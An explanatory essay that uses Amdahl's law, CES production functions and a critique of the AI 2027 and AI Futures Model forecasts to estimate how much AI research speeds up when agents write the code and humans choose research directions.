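# How much faster AI research goes when machines write the code and humans choose the directions

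## Why a hundredfold speedup in coding is not a hundredfold speedup in research

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do much of it. Most of the work is experimental. Staff change how a model learns, train a model with the change, and measure whether the result is better. Until about 2025 people did nearly all of this by hand. Since then the companies have passed a growing part of it to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that write code, run it, read the errors and try again, sometimes for hours without help. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

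Agents have taken over some parts of AI research faster than others, and they do best when somebody has already decided what to build or test. Anthropic rates Claude as equal to skilled people, or better, at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but well behind them at choosing goals. Research has therefore entered a stage, of unknown length, in which machines write the code and humans choose the directions. The speed of research during this stage matters a good deal for forecasting AI, since faster research brings more capable systems sooner. Research will not go a hundred times faster just because coding does, and the size of the shortfall depends on how the machines' work and the humans' work fit together.

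### The research loop

The most detailed description of the work, though slightly old, is in *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024). Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research institute Epoch AI when agents could do little of their job. They described a cycle that begins when a researcher chooses a question and plans an experiment. The researcher then writes a first working version of the code, does a lot of debugging, and sometimes rewrites the code to run faster or at larger scale. Next the researcher books computing time, launches the job, watches the logs, and restarts the job when a machine fails. Finally the researcher reads the results, decides what they mean for the original idea, and picks the next question. A bug or an odd number partway through can lead to a smaller cycle with its own hypothesis and test. Researchers also read other people's work and talk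 to colleagues throughout.

The research cycle has two kinds of work. Implementation is coding, launching, monitoring and debugging experiments whose purpose someone has already chosen. Direction-setting is choosing and ranking questions and experiments, and deciding what the results imply. Anthropic divides its own work in nearly the same way, calling the two kinds "engineering" and "research".

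*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, instead divides the work by job title, between research engineers and research scientists. It takes two of Owen's headings and assigns "designing experiments" to the scientists and "analyzing results" to the engineers. But for Owen's interviewees, designing experiments was mostly coding and debugging, and analyzing results meant working out whether a hypothesis had held up. Classified by task, designing experiments is therefore implementation and analyzing results is direction-setting, the reverse of what the job titles suggest.

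Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed that planning and hypotheses matter enormously, but described spending little dedicated time on them. All eight talked about how long engineering and debugging can take. One reckoned that an agent able to implement and run well-defined experiments would take over 60% of their working time. Another thought debugging was probably 70% of the time they spent coding. A third put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project", because well-defined coding was the easy part for them.

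These are guesses that eight people made in conversation, without timing anything. Half is still a reasonable round number, and it is close to the median answer when Thomas Kwa asks people what they find plausible. Kwa works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. He used the figure in a 2026 note but said he was substantially uncertain about it.

The interviewee who expected to save only hours or days also objected to separating coding from choosing directions. In a new experiment, the researcher discovers which decisions are involved by writing the code, and someone who never made those decisions will have a harder time working out why a result looks strange. If that is right, handing over the code slows direction-setting, and none of the formulas below includes that slowdown.

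### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl published an argument about the limits of machines with many processors. Some parts of a program can run on many processors at once and other parts have to run in order, so adding processors speeds up only some of the work. Write β for the share of the original time that the accelerated part took, and g for how many times faster it now goes. The speedup of the whole is

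S = 1 / [(1 − β) + β/g]

The overall speedup is the old total time divided by the new total time. If a project takes 100 hours, half coding and half thinking, making the coding a hundred times faster cuts it from 50 hours to half an hour. The thinking still takes 50 hours, so the project takes 50.5 hours and goes 1.98 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would go only twice as fast. The overall gain is large only when coding took up nearly all of the original time. If coding was 90% of that time, a hundredfold speedup in coding makes the project 9.2 times as fast, and if it was 99%, about 50 times as fast.

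In Amdahl's law, β is the share of time that coding took before AI. METR (2026), in an analysis of its own staff's sessions with a coding agent, gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours of the day coding with AI, at a fourfold saving, and four hours in meetings. By hand, the coding would have taken sixteen hours and the whole day's output twenty, so β is 0.8 and the total speedup is 2.5 times, which matches METR's figure. Using the share of time the researcher spends coding now, β = 0.5, would give only 1.6. β therefore can't be read directly from the timesheets of a company that already uses agents heavily.

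Anthropic has run into this effect. As its staff produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck, and employees now come up with more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. One view at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe was that agents will automate coding and running experiments, and research will then go only as fast as people can do the remaining work. Those who expected faster progress replied that such bottlenecks tend to be overcome soon after they appear. This disagreement is about how long the stage will last, whereas Amdahl's law concerns how fast research can go during it.

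### When staff can move their time

Amdahl's law, applied to research, assumes that every unit of finished research takes a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of thinking. But a research team can change the proportions. When experiments take less effort, people can run more of them for each idea and use the results to answer questions they would otherwise have had to reason out.

Economists handle this sort of choice with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of several inputs into an amount of output. Kwa uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

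Y = [β·C^ρ + (1 − β)·D^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

C is the amount of implementation and D the amount of direction-setting, each measured relative to its pre-AI level, so both start at 1. Y is what the staff's labour produces, and β is again the pre-AI share of time spent on coding. The important parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Kwa's examples are left and right shoes, where σ is close to 0 because a second left shoe is no use, and butter and margarine, where σ is high because either will do.

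At σ = 1 the formula as written breaks down, because ρ becomes 0 and 1/ρ has no value. The limit as σ approaches 1 is a simpler formula, which economists call Cobb-Douglas:

Y = C^β · D^(1−β)

With β = 0.5, running four times as many experiments with the same amount of thinking doubles output, and running four hundred times as many multiplies it by twenty, so more experiments always increase output, but with steeply diminishing returns.

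Now let AI make an hour of coding g times as productive and give no help with anything else. The staff have the same number of hours as before, and Kwa assumes that they divide those hours in whatever way yields the most research, both before and after. Output then rises by the factor

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ = 0, both exponents become −1 and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, U = 1 / [β/g + (1 − β)]. This is the special case in which experiments and thinking cannot replace each other at all. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas form, U = g^β.

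The assumption about hours doesn't fully hold, because people also code for fun or because the company has told them to use the tools. To the extent that they do, the real gain is smaller than U.

### A thirtyfold speedup, worked through

Suppose staff spend half their time on implementation, and agents make that work 30 times faster but don't speed up the other half. The formula gives three rather different results, depending on σ.

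| σ | Share of time on implementation afterwards | Implementation done | Direction-setting done | Labour output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 3% | 1.94× | 1.94× | 1.94× |
| 0.5 | 15% | 9.3× | 1.69× | 2.86× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 50% | 30× | 1× | 5.48× |

At σ = 0, an extra experiment adds nothing to output without extra thinking. The staff cut coding to 3% of their hours and spend the rest thinking, so they think almost twice as much and run just enough experiments to match. All of the gain comes from the freed hours, and output would not have risen if the staff had divided their time as before.

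Under Cobb-Douglas, the team divides its time as before, so it does the same amount of thinking, runs thirty times as many experiments, and produces 5.48 times the output. At σ = 0.5, the team uses the speedup partly to do more thinking and partly to run more experiments.

The three answers disagree about how far extra experiments can make up for no extra thinking. Sometimes they can replace a lot of it. A researcher choosing a learning rate (the setting for how big a step a model takes each time it updates) used to rely on experience for a good first guess. When machines write the code, the same researcher can try thirty values and take the best one, so experience matters less. Extra experiments are less useful for deciding whether a whole approach to training is worth six months. Thirty clean experiments inside the wrong approach don't help much, and somebody still has to read all thirty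 results, which is direction-setting too. Real research mixes both cases, and σ is a crude average over the mixture. It may well change, too, since a sensible team spends its first extra experiments where they replace the most thought, and the next thousand will be less useful.

With a hundredfold speedup in coding, the three answers become 1.98, 3.31 and 10. Even at σ = 2, where experiments replace thought quite easily, the answer is about 50. For every σ below 1, the answer also has a ceiling (4 at σ = 0.5) however fast coding gets, because people still do some of the work.

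*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures σ in a neighbouring field, software development. It tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they took up successive generations of AI coding tools, and compares them with similar developers a year earlier. With all the tools together, lines of code rose about 17-fold, pull requests (bundles of changes offered for review) 2.5-fold, and software releases 1.3-fold. The pattern fits an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. In the thirtyfold example, σ = 0.25 would give a labour output of 2.28.

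I would not apply that number directly to AI research, because a public release has to pass review, while much experimental code is run once and discarded.

### Four things people call productivity

The factor U describes what a fixed staff gets done in a fixed number of hours. Companies and surveys often publish something else under the same name. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), separates four quantities. (Mythos is an Anthropic model, and Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation.)

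A company's serial labour acceleration is how many times faster its employees would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to exactly make up for losing its AI tools. U is a serial labour acceleration because, in the CES model, staff who do everything U times faster produce U times as much.

Parallel labour acceleration measures the benefit of AI tools by how many more people of the same quality would be needed to replace them. Greenblatt considers a given parallel figure much less useful than the same serial one. Ten people can't take ten consecutive steps at once, and they have to keep each other informed, so the same AI help should produce a bigger number when measured in headcount. Survey respondents may not distinguish between the two measures, though. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking how long their last month's work would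 have taken without AI and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, would be needed to replace them. METR expected larger answers to the question about copies but did not clearly get them.

A third quantity is the speedup on the tasks people do now, meaning how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This tends to overstate how much AI helps, because AI has changed what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in two hours that would have taken forty by hand. The speedup on that task is twentyfold, but if the dashboard is worth about as much as three hours of the researcher's ordinary work, those two hours produced about 1.5 times their usual value. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), a short mathematical treatment of how people reallocate time, calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks."

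According to METR (2026), under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value is at least the speedup on the old mix of tasks and at most the speedup on the new mix. The speedup on the old mix leaves out what people gain by rearranging their work. The speedup on the new mix counts the dashboard as forty hours' work, though it was worth only about three.

The median survey respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on the wording of the question. Both figures are self-reports, and in an earlier METR experiment people overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. METR employees, who presumably know that result, gave the lowest value estimates of any group in the survey.

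The transcript analysis supports the same conclusion. It covered 5,305 sessions by seven METR staff in January 2026 and used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings were about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on the real gain. In a sample of eight pull requests from one employee, about 47% of the estimated hours were for work that would not have been done without AI.

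The last quantity is the share of work that AI does, such as Anthropic's 80% of merged code. It is the easiest to count but the least useful for forecasting. In the thirtyfold example, agents could write every line of code, and labour output might still be 1.94 or 5.48 times its old level.

### From labour output to AI progress

Even a correct figure for serial labour acceleration covers only labour. Experiments also need chips, and a team that can write thirty times as many experiments may not have enough chips to run them. Three of Owen's interviewees already named computing power as a practical obstacle in 2024.

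Software progress means improvement in algorithms and data that gets more capability from the same computing power. It depends on labour and on experiment compute, the computing power a company sets aside for research experiments. Greenblatt says that if staff worked X times faster *and* had X times the experiment compute, software progress would be X times faster. If staff worked X times faster with the same experiment compute, the speedup would be smaller. The AI R&D progress multiplier is forecasters' term for how many times faster software progress is with AI help than without it.

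Overall AI progress includes more than software progress, because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power. Faster coding does little to get the next data centre built sooner, so this part of progress continues at roughly its old pace, and overall progress speeds up less than software progress does. With Greenblatt's rough constants, a fourfold serial labour acceleration makes software progress about 2.15 times faster and overall progress 1.75 times faster. All of these figures are rates at a given moment, and they don't account for the fact that further improvements tend to get harder to find.

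## The AI 2027 forecast: a superhuman coder makes software progress five times faster

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. Its technical supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), estimates how quickly AI would keep improving once it could do all the coding in AI research. In the scenario, the leading company, a fictional one called OpenBrain, has such an AI in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that software progress would then be five times as fast as it would be without AI's help, with humans still choosing the directions.

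The fivefold speedup is relative to research on the same chips without any AI from after 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed at software progress directly, by listing how a company's research would change if code were easy to produce, rather than working out labour output first and converting it into progress.

### What counts as a superhuman coder

To count as a superhuman coder (SC), an AI system must need so little computing power that the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers on 5% of its computing budget. Each agent must, on average, finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's top coder. The system must also be 30 times faster than other top coders in their own specialities.

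The speed refers to how quickly an agent finishes tasks. It doesn't have to think or type 30 times faster than a person, and it may run several copies of the model at once. Time spent waiting for experiments doesn't count against it. The 5% is roughly the share of computing power that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected companies to spend on automated research by then.

Coding tasks include implementing an experiment, but not thinking of it or deciding that it should come first. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is an AI that can also do those things as well as the best human researcher. It must meet the same requirements of 30 times the number and 30 times the speed.

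Kokotajlo and Lifland separated implementation from choosing experiments because they expected implementation to be easier to automate. Companies have plenty of code to train models on, and they can make more because a program's output is fairly easy to check. Checking whether somebody chose the right experiment is much harder. The AI systems of early 2025 already helped more with coding than with choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore expected a period in which elite human scientists direct large teams of agents.

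The boundary between choosing directions and implementing them is blurry in practice. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the first superhuman coder would choose experiments about as well as a researcher at the 25th percentile of the company. Implementation also involves many small choices. Schwarz (2025), in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*, gives the example of optimising a kernel, a low-level routine that runs on the chip. Even if humans pick the project, a team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, which agent does which part, and how to put the pieces together. Schwarz's forecasting company, FutureSearch, thought this kind of coordination was the most likely source of unforeseen difficulty. Its median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2033, later than the 2028 and 2030 given by the two other forecasters who worked on the scenario's timeline.

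### From a hundredfold to fivefold

Most of the company's computing power goes into one big training run. The teams share the rest, and each does about one small training run a week, with even smaller ones in between to find bugs. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiments.

A superhuman coder makes coding almost instant. The definition already guarantees a factor of 30, and the agents also outnumber the human coders and are better than most of them, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that coding goes about 100 times faster. But experiments take as long to run as before, and people still have to discuss the results and decide what to do next.

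Amdahl's law would give a fivefold speedup here only if coding had been 81% of the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead reach 5 by guessing at the gains from four changes they think a company would make to how it runs experiments if code took almost no effort to write.

The largest gain comes from flexible prioritisation. Suppose a company's most important team normally gets 20% of the chips. If the company gave it all of them today, the team would go only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be idle or doing something unimportant while the team wrote code. With a superhuman coder, the next experiment is ready soon after the last one ends, so the same team could go about five times as fast. The other teams would have to wait, so the guess is that research as a whole would go 1.5 to 3 times as fast.

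The company could also run smaller experiments. Some research loses most of its value at small scale, but the company can put more effort into research that needs few chips, such as work on scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it work as an agent.

Reducing waste brings a similar gain. Agents can look for bugs before an experiment starts, watch it while it runs, and stop it when the answer is clear. In 2025, companies often left even medium-sized experiments running overnight with nobody watching. Finally, each experiment can test more variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations.

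But Kokotajlo and Lifland lower their estimate to account for the agents' lack of diversity. The agents are copies of each other, so they may share a blind spot, and they have only the humans to ask for a different perspective.

| Change | Guessed effect on research speed | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
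| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| All five multiplied | 1.9 to 18 | 5.8 |

The midpoints here are geometric means (the square root of the low end times the high end), which suit numbers that are multiplied together. Ordinary averages would give 6.7. Kokotajlo and Lifland ran the ranges through a simulation and got 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. That interval follows if the errors in the five guesses are independent, so that a high guess tends to offset a low one. If all five are too high for a common reason, the interval is too narrow, and they warn that their real uncertainty is larger.

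AI 2027 then rounds its estimate to 5. The list might be missing some uses of a superhuman coder, such as building better training tasks, and it ignores any help the coder gives with choosing experiments. Both would raise the estimate. The estimate could also be too high, because human thinking and planning might become a bottleneck earlier than assumed, and the same method gave an implausibly high answer for the superhuman researcher.

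The four gains are nearly all ways of getting more out of the same chips. The list omits the freed working hours, which account for the whole gain under Amdahl's law. The extra work for the people who have to read all the new results appears only as a caveat. So AI 2027 treats experiment compute as the scarce input and mostly assumes that human direction-setting will keep up.

The estimate for the superhuman coder also assumes that research speeds up in full proportion to the compute saved, or that "compute savings directly translate to research velocity". The estimate for the superhuman researcher uses a much weaker relation, in which a team with a tenth of the compute still works at 40% of its old speed. On that curve, doubling the compute makes research only about 1.3 times as fast. A reasonable defence of the stronger assumption is that the curve describes people who still spend much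 of their time coding, and compute should matter more once coding takes no time, though nobody has measured how much more.

### Four months from coder to researcher

To estimate how long humans would go on choosing the directions, Kokotajlo and Lifland started with an artificial scenario in which a company has just built a superhuman coder but may not use it for research. They asked how long the company's human staff, with a fixed supply of chips, would take to build a superhuman researcher. They divided the possibilities into four cases.

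AI 2027 gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher. People are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate, and research may turn out to require few skills that coding doesn't.

In the second case (25%), the coder lacks some research skills only because nobody trained it in them. Staff would need about 2 years to build new training tasks, such as managing a team of agents to replicate a paper, or predicting the result of an experiment before it runs. In the third case (30%), the new training would also need much more computing power than training the coder did, so staff would first have to find more efficient algorithms, and the whole process would take about 5 years.

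The remaining 30% is for a scientific obstacle. A researcher might have to learn from much less data than a coder does, or training a good researcher might require a new method because research is so hard to grade. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed 5 years for this too, because the field has overcome many such barriers in years rather than decades.

The forecast gives a 15% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher takes no further work. Otherwise, the median is 4 years of human-only work, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. AI shortens this time. At a steady multiplier of 5, four years of work would take 0.8 years. But the simulation gradually raises the multiplier from 5 to 25, the figure for a superhuman researcher, so the median falls to 0.3 years, or about four months, and the 90th percentile is 0.95 years. Four forecasters at FutureSearch separately estimated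 0.55 years, with an upper end of 2.1 years.

The four-month estimate therefore depends on the 25x multiplier as well as the 5x one. It also depends on agents gradually taking over direction-setting, which raises the multiplier along the way. If agents gave no useful help with choosing experiments until they were as good as the best humans, the multiplier would stay near 5 and the stage would last more than twice as long.

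### Twenty-five times for the researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods for the superhuman researcher and kept two. One starts from a simple scenario in which everyone at the company works 30 times faster but is otherwise the same. Experiments don't run any faster, so each hour's worth of a person's work has only a thirtieth of the usual compute.

To estimate how much having less compute slows research, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers on Slack how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60% of their current speed, and individual answers ranged from 20% to no slowdown. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 40% because research at the leading companies uses more compute. (They also had a Twitter poll with 185 answers about having ten times *more* compute, where the median was a speedup of between 1.2 and 2.) Extending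 the 40% from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth, they got 22%, and 30 times 22% is about 7. The formula in their footnote gives 26%, which would make the result nearly 8, but that difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then added what the scenario leaves out. Having 30 times as many workers, on top of the speed, adds a factor of 3, which they estimated by brainstorming what the extra workers could do. Making everyone as good as the best researcher adds a factor of 2.5. To estimate this, they asked eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, and they took the square root because real companies already have some excellent people. Lack of diversity then roughly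 halves the total, which comes to 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

The other method uses interviews. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports conversations held in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewer asked each to imagine that the company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times faster than the original, while compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate.

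Most of the five thought the running time of experiments would be the main limit. Forethought puts their estimates at 2 to 20 times the current pace of AI progress. One expected three years of progress to take two, while another expected sixty years of progress to take three. They also disagreed about how much better the copies would be at choosing research directions. One thought many people already choose experiments well and noisy results limit how much better anyone could get. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest and the copies would find more of them.

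Kokotajlo and Lifland summarised the answers as about 5. They doubled this to convert overall AI progress to software progress, which they took to be about half of the total. They then multiplied by 2.5 because a superhuman researcher matches the best employee, while the copies only match existing employees. The result was 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

They were surprised at how closely the two methods agreed, and settled on 25. The agreement is a bit less impressive than it looks, because both numbers include a factor of 2.5 from the same eight friends. Without it, both methods give about 10, so together they support a tenfold speedup from a very large number of very fast workers of ordinary quality. Forethought also cautions that it found its five interviewees through personal contacts and that they mostly represent people who expect quick progress.

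### The same method gives 417

Kokotajlo and Lifland threw out the method that had produced the 5. They had started from the superhuman coder's multiplier and listed what a superhuman researcher would add. Three items each range from 1.5 to 3: better prioritisation, better experiment design and early stopping, and even smaller experiments. Fancier experiments add 1.1 to 1.5. Better research taste appears twice, once because more agents think about each choice (2 to 8) and once because the agents are better at it (1.5 to 5). Lack of diversity multiplies the total by between 0.3 and 1.

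Multiplying these factors gives 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. The authors wrote that this "feels too high" and used the surveys instead.

If multiplying guesses gives an answer 17 times too high for the researcher, it may well give one that is too high for the coder. The product can be huge even when each guess looks modest, because it is easy to count the same gain twice or to forget that fixing one bottleneck makes the next one matter more. The coder's estimate multiplies fewer guesses, so its error should be smaller. A crude correction is to shrink both answers by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, which takes the researcher's from 417 to 25 and the coder's from 5.8 to about 2.6.

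The interviews offer a second check. The five researchers also guessed at the separate gains from bug-free experiments, better design, smaller experiments and better use of resources. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that these guesses multiply to an average of 14, while the researchers' direct answers averaged 5. The same kind of correction would turn 5.8 into about 2.9. This is weak evidence because the average combines very different answers. One interviewee's separate guesses multiply to at least 400, against a direct answer of 20. Another's multiply to only about 1.5, although that person expected three years of progress to take one year.

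Research taste, which isn't on the coder's list, explains only part of the excess, so the 5 can't be defended on that basis alone. The two taste factors together contribute about 11, and 417 divided by 11 is still 38, well above 25. Some of the excess must then come from prioritisation, smaller experiments and the other items that the two lists share. One could also defend the 5 by arguing that 25 is too low. That figure depends on a handful of informal surveys, and if the true figure is 100, much less needs correcting.

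A comparison within the surviving method also makes the multiplier of 5 look high. Making everyone 30 times faster at everything, including thinking and deciding, gives a multiplier of 7, only 2 more than the superhuman coder, which speeds up only the coding. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the 5 also reflects many more workers and top-level skill, and the 7 includes neither. Still, the gap is surprisingly small given how much faster thinking and deciding would be.

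A final estimate uses labour output. Under Cobb-Douglas, a hundredfold speedup in coding gives a tenfold gain in labour. If Greenblatt's conversion from labour to software progress is a power law, that gain would make software progress about 3.6 times as fast. At σ = 0.5, software progress would be about 1.9 times as fast.

These checks all give speedups of roughly 2 to 4 times. Each depends on guesses no better than the original ones, so they can't rule out 5, but they suggest that 5 is near the top of the plausible range while humans still choose the directions.

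### Newman's objection and the replies

The best-known criticism of the multipliers is *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, by the software engineer Steve Newman (2025). It mainly concerns the later stages of the forecast, where the multiplier goes from 25 to 250 and then to 2,000. Speedups that large are possible only if AI accelerates practically every detail of the work. Besides running experiments, people collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of these activities will be harder to automate than others.

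In the discussion under the essay, Newman gave a numerical example. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work, and AI is no real help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can't go more than a hundred times faster, however good AI is at the other 190.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already tried to answer this sort of argument. They imagined an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but useless at implementing them. Even if implementation took half of the researchers' time and went no faster than before, progress could more than double because the experiments would be so much better. Newman replied that this works only if progress equals the speed of implementation multiplied by the quality of the choices, and that real research has many more parts. Newman also expected skill at choosing experiments to arrive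 late.

The imagined AI is the opposite of a superhuman coder, which is superb at implementation but leaves the research choices to humans. Better choices may well overcome the limit described by Amdahl's law later on, but they can't explain a fivefold speedup while humans are still making the choices. The forecast's only explanation for that speedup is its list of ways to use the chips better.

Ryan Greenblatt persuaded Newman by replying that a superhuman AI researcher is, by definition, at least as good as the best humans at whatever would otherwise hold the work up. A company that still has ten stubborn activities left over hasn't reached the milestone yet. Greenblatt compared this with pure mathematics, where a huge number of copies of the thousand best mathematicians, all running a thousand times faster, would surely make progress more than a thousand times faster, however varied the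 work is. Compute could still limit AI research, and Greenblatt thought that an argument against the large multipliers had to be about compute.

In the same discussion, Greenblatt conceded that Newman's point about varied tasks applies to the superhuman coder, but doubted it would change the outcome much. Greenblatt also thought the forecast's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long. One of the forecast's authors replied that the analysis "stands firm" and already allows for these bottlenecks, but added that they were very uncertain.

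In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. The difficulty comes earlier, because a superhuman researcher may take much longer to build if it has to be good at everything involved in making better models. Newman said this might lengthen his estimates. He still found the very high multipliers hard to accept when the supply of chips, data and human experts is fairly fixed. Lifland admitted that he had not put much effort into defining which activities count. The definition was meant to include everything that researchers and engineers at the companies do, with data collection treated separately.

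The retraction does little to support the figure of 5. A superhuman coder must be excellent at all the engineering, but the definition leaves direction-setting to people. Under Amdahl's law, that unaccelerated work limits the overall speedup.

The usual reply to concerns about compute is that better researchers need less of it. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* makes this argument and notes that about half of the growth in AI capability since 2020 came from better algorithms. Greenblatt guessed that a typical employee of an AI company is ten times worse at using compute than the best one. If so, an AI with better research taste could get much more out of the same compute. But a superhuman coder doesn't improve the taste of the people in charge, so it can save compute only through cleaner and better-run experiments.

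Greenblatt later developed the case for large multipliers in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025), a thought experiment comparing three imaginary companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp has 4,000 employees and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800, none better than NormalCorp's median employee, and a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 workers, all world-class, and the equivalent of fifty years. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year. If so, the similar step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should also be worth at least a factor of 10, and Greenblatt's best guess is about 20.

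The weak point is the assumption that gains and losses are symmetrical. A wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the crop, but a hundred times the water wouldn't add much to the harvest. If AI companies now have about the right balance of staff and chips, extra labour could have a similarly small effect. Greenblatt doubts that the present balance is special, because the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without such a narrow balance appearing. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show how strongly compute limits research today. AutomatedCorp's workers also do all the thinking as well as the coding, so a factor of 20 for them doesn't show how much of that gain a company would get from automating the coding alone.

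In December 2025 the authors added a note to the forecast admitting that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and replaced the forecast with a new model that treats coding labour, experiment compute and research taste as separate inputs.

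## The AI Futures Model: coding labour, experiment compute and research taste as separate inputs

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed the fivefold speedup from automated coding. Its replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), calculates the speedup from a chain of equations. The forecasters still have to guess the answers to narrower questions, such as how much a company would slow down with a tenth of its chips.

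The equations are easiest to follow in Thomas Kwa's summary in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the announcement.

### From coding to software progress

Coding consists of many tasks, and agents can do more of them as AI gets more capable. The model measures capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, S. If S doubles, a company gets the same capability from half the chips.

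On each coding task i, human labour and agents' labour simply add up:

G_i = H_i + η_i·A_i

H_i is the human labour on the task, A_i is the computing power that runs agents on it, and η_i is how much human labour a unit of that computing power replaces. η_i is zero until agents can do the task at all, and then it grows with capability. The company divides its coders and its agents among the tasks in the most productive way. Total coding labour is then

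L = (∫₀¹ G_i^(−2) di)^(−1/2)

Coding labour is again a CES function, this time of a range of tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of one third, so a surplus of one kind of code makes up only slightly for a shortage of another. If agents can do 80% of the tasks almost without limit, people concentrate on the other 20%, and coding labour rises about 11-fold, compared with the fivefold rise that Amdahl's law would give.

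Because extra coders are worth less than extra speed, the model raises L to the power 0.5. Four times as many coders are worth one staff working twice as fast. Coding labour then combines with experiment compute, K, to give experiment throughput, X:

X = [α·(K^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α)·(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = −0.155

The power of 0.65 reflects diminishing returns to extra chips, and α is the weight on compute. A ρ of −0.155 means an elasticity of substitution of 0.87, a little below the Cobb-Douglas value of 1.

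Research effort, R, is throughput multiplied by research taste, T, the value gained per experiment:

R = T·X

Finally, research effort improves the software:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)·R

Dividing both sides by S shows that software efficiency grows at the rate R/S^β. With the model's median β of 0.315, the growth rate from a constant research effort halves by the time the software is nine times as efficient, because the easy improvements have already been made. Better software also raises effective compute, which makes the agents better at coding and at choosing experiments, and this increases research effort.

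| Quantity | Default | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between coding tasks | 0.33 (ρ = −2) | Assumption |
| Exponent for parallel coding labour | 0.5 | Assumption |
| Elasticity between coding labour and experiment compute | 0.87 (ρ = −0.155) | Guesses about hypothetical companies |
| Exponent for experiment compute | 0.65 | Guesses about hypothetical companies |
| Taste of a top researcher | 3.7 times the median | Judgement |
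| Growth of AI taste | 0.248 doublings per doubling of effective compute | Past speed of AI through the human range on other measures |
| Difficulty of further software progress, β | 0.315 | An estimate its authors call fairly aggressive |

The model uses measurements mainly in the form of trends. Its first version used METR's time horizons, the length of coding task that an AI system can complete, to estimate how much effective compute full coding automation would need. But nobody knows how long a time horizon full automation requires, and most of the numbers in the table have not been measured directly. The AI Futures Project describes the parameters that lack data as intuitive guesses.

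### How far coding alone can go

Suppose a company's coding becomes cheaper and cheaper while its chips and its researchers' taste stay the same. To see what happens, choose units so that K^0.65 and L^0.5 both start at 1. Throughput then starts at 1 too. As L grows without limit, (L^0.5)^ρ shrinks to zero, because ρ is negative. Only the compute term is left, and throughput approaches

X = α^(1/ρ)

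With ρ = −0.155 and an illustrative α of 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5^(−6.45), or about 87. Unlimited coding labour would therefore let the company do about 87 times as much experimental work on the same chips.

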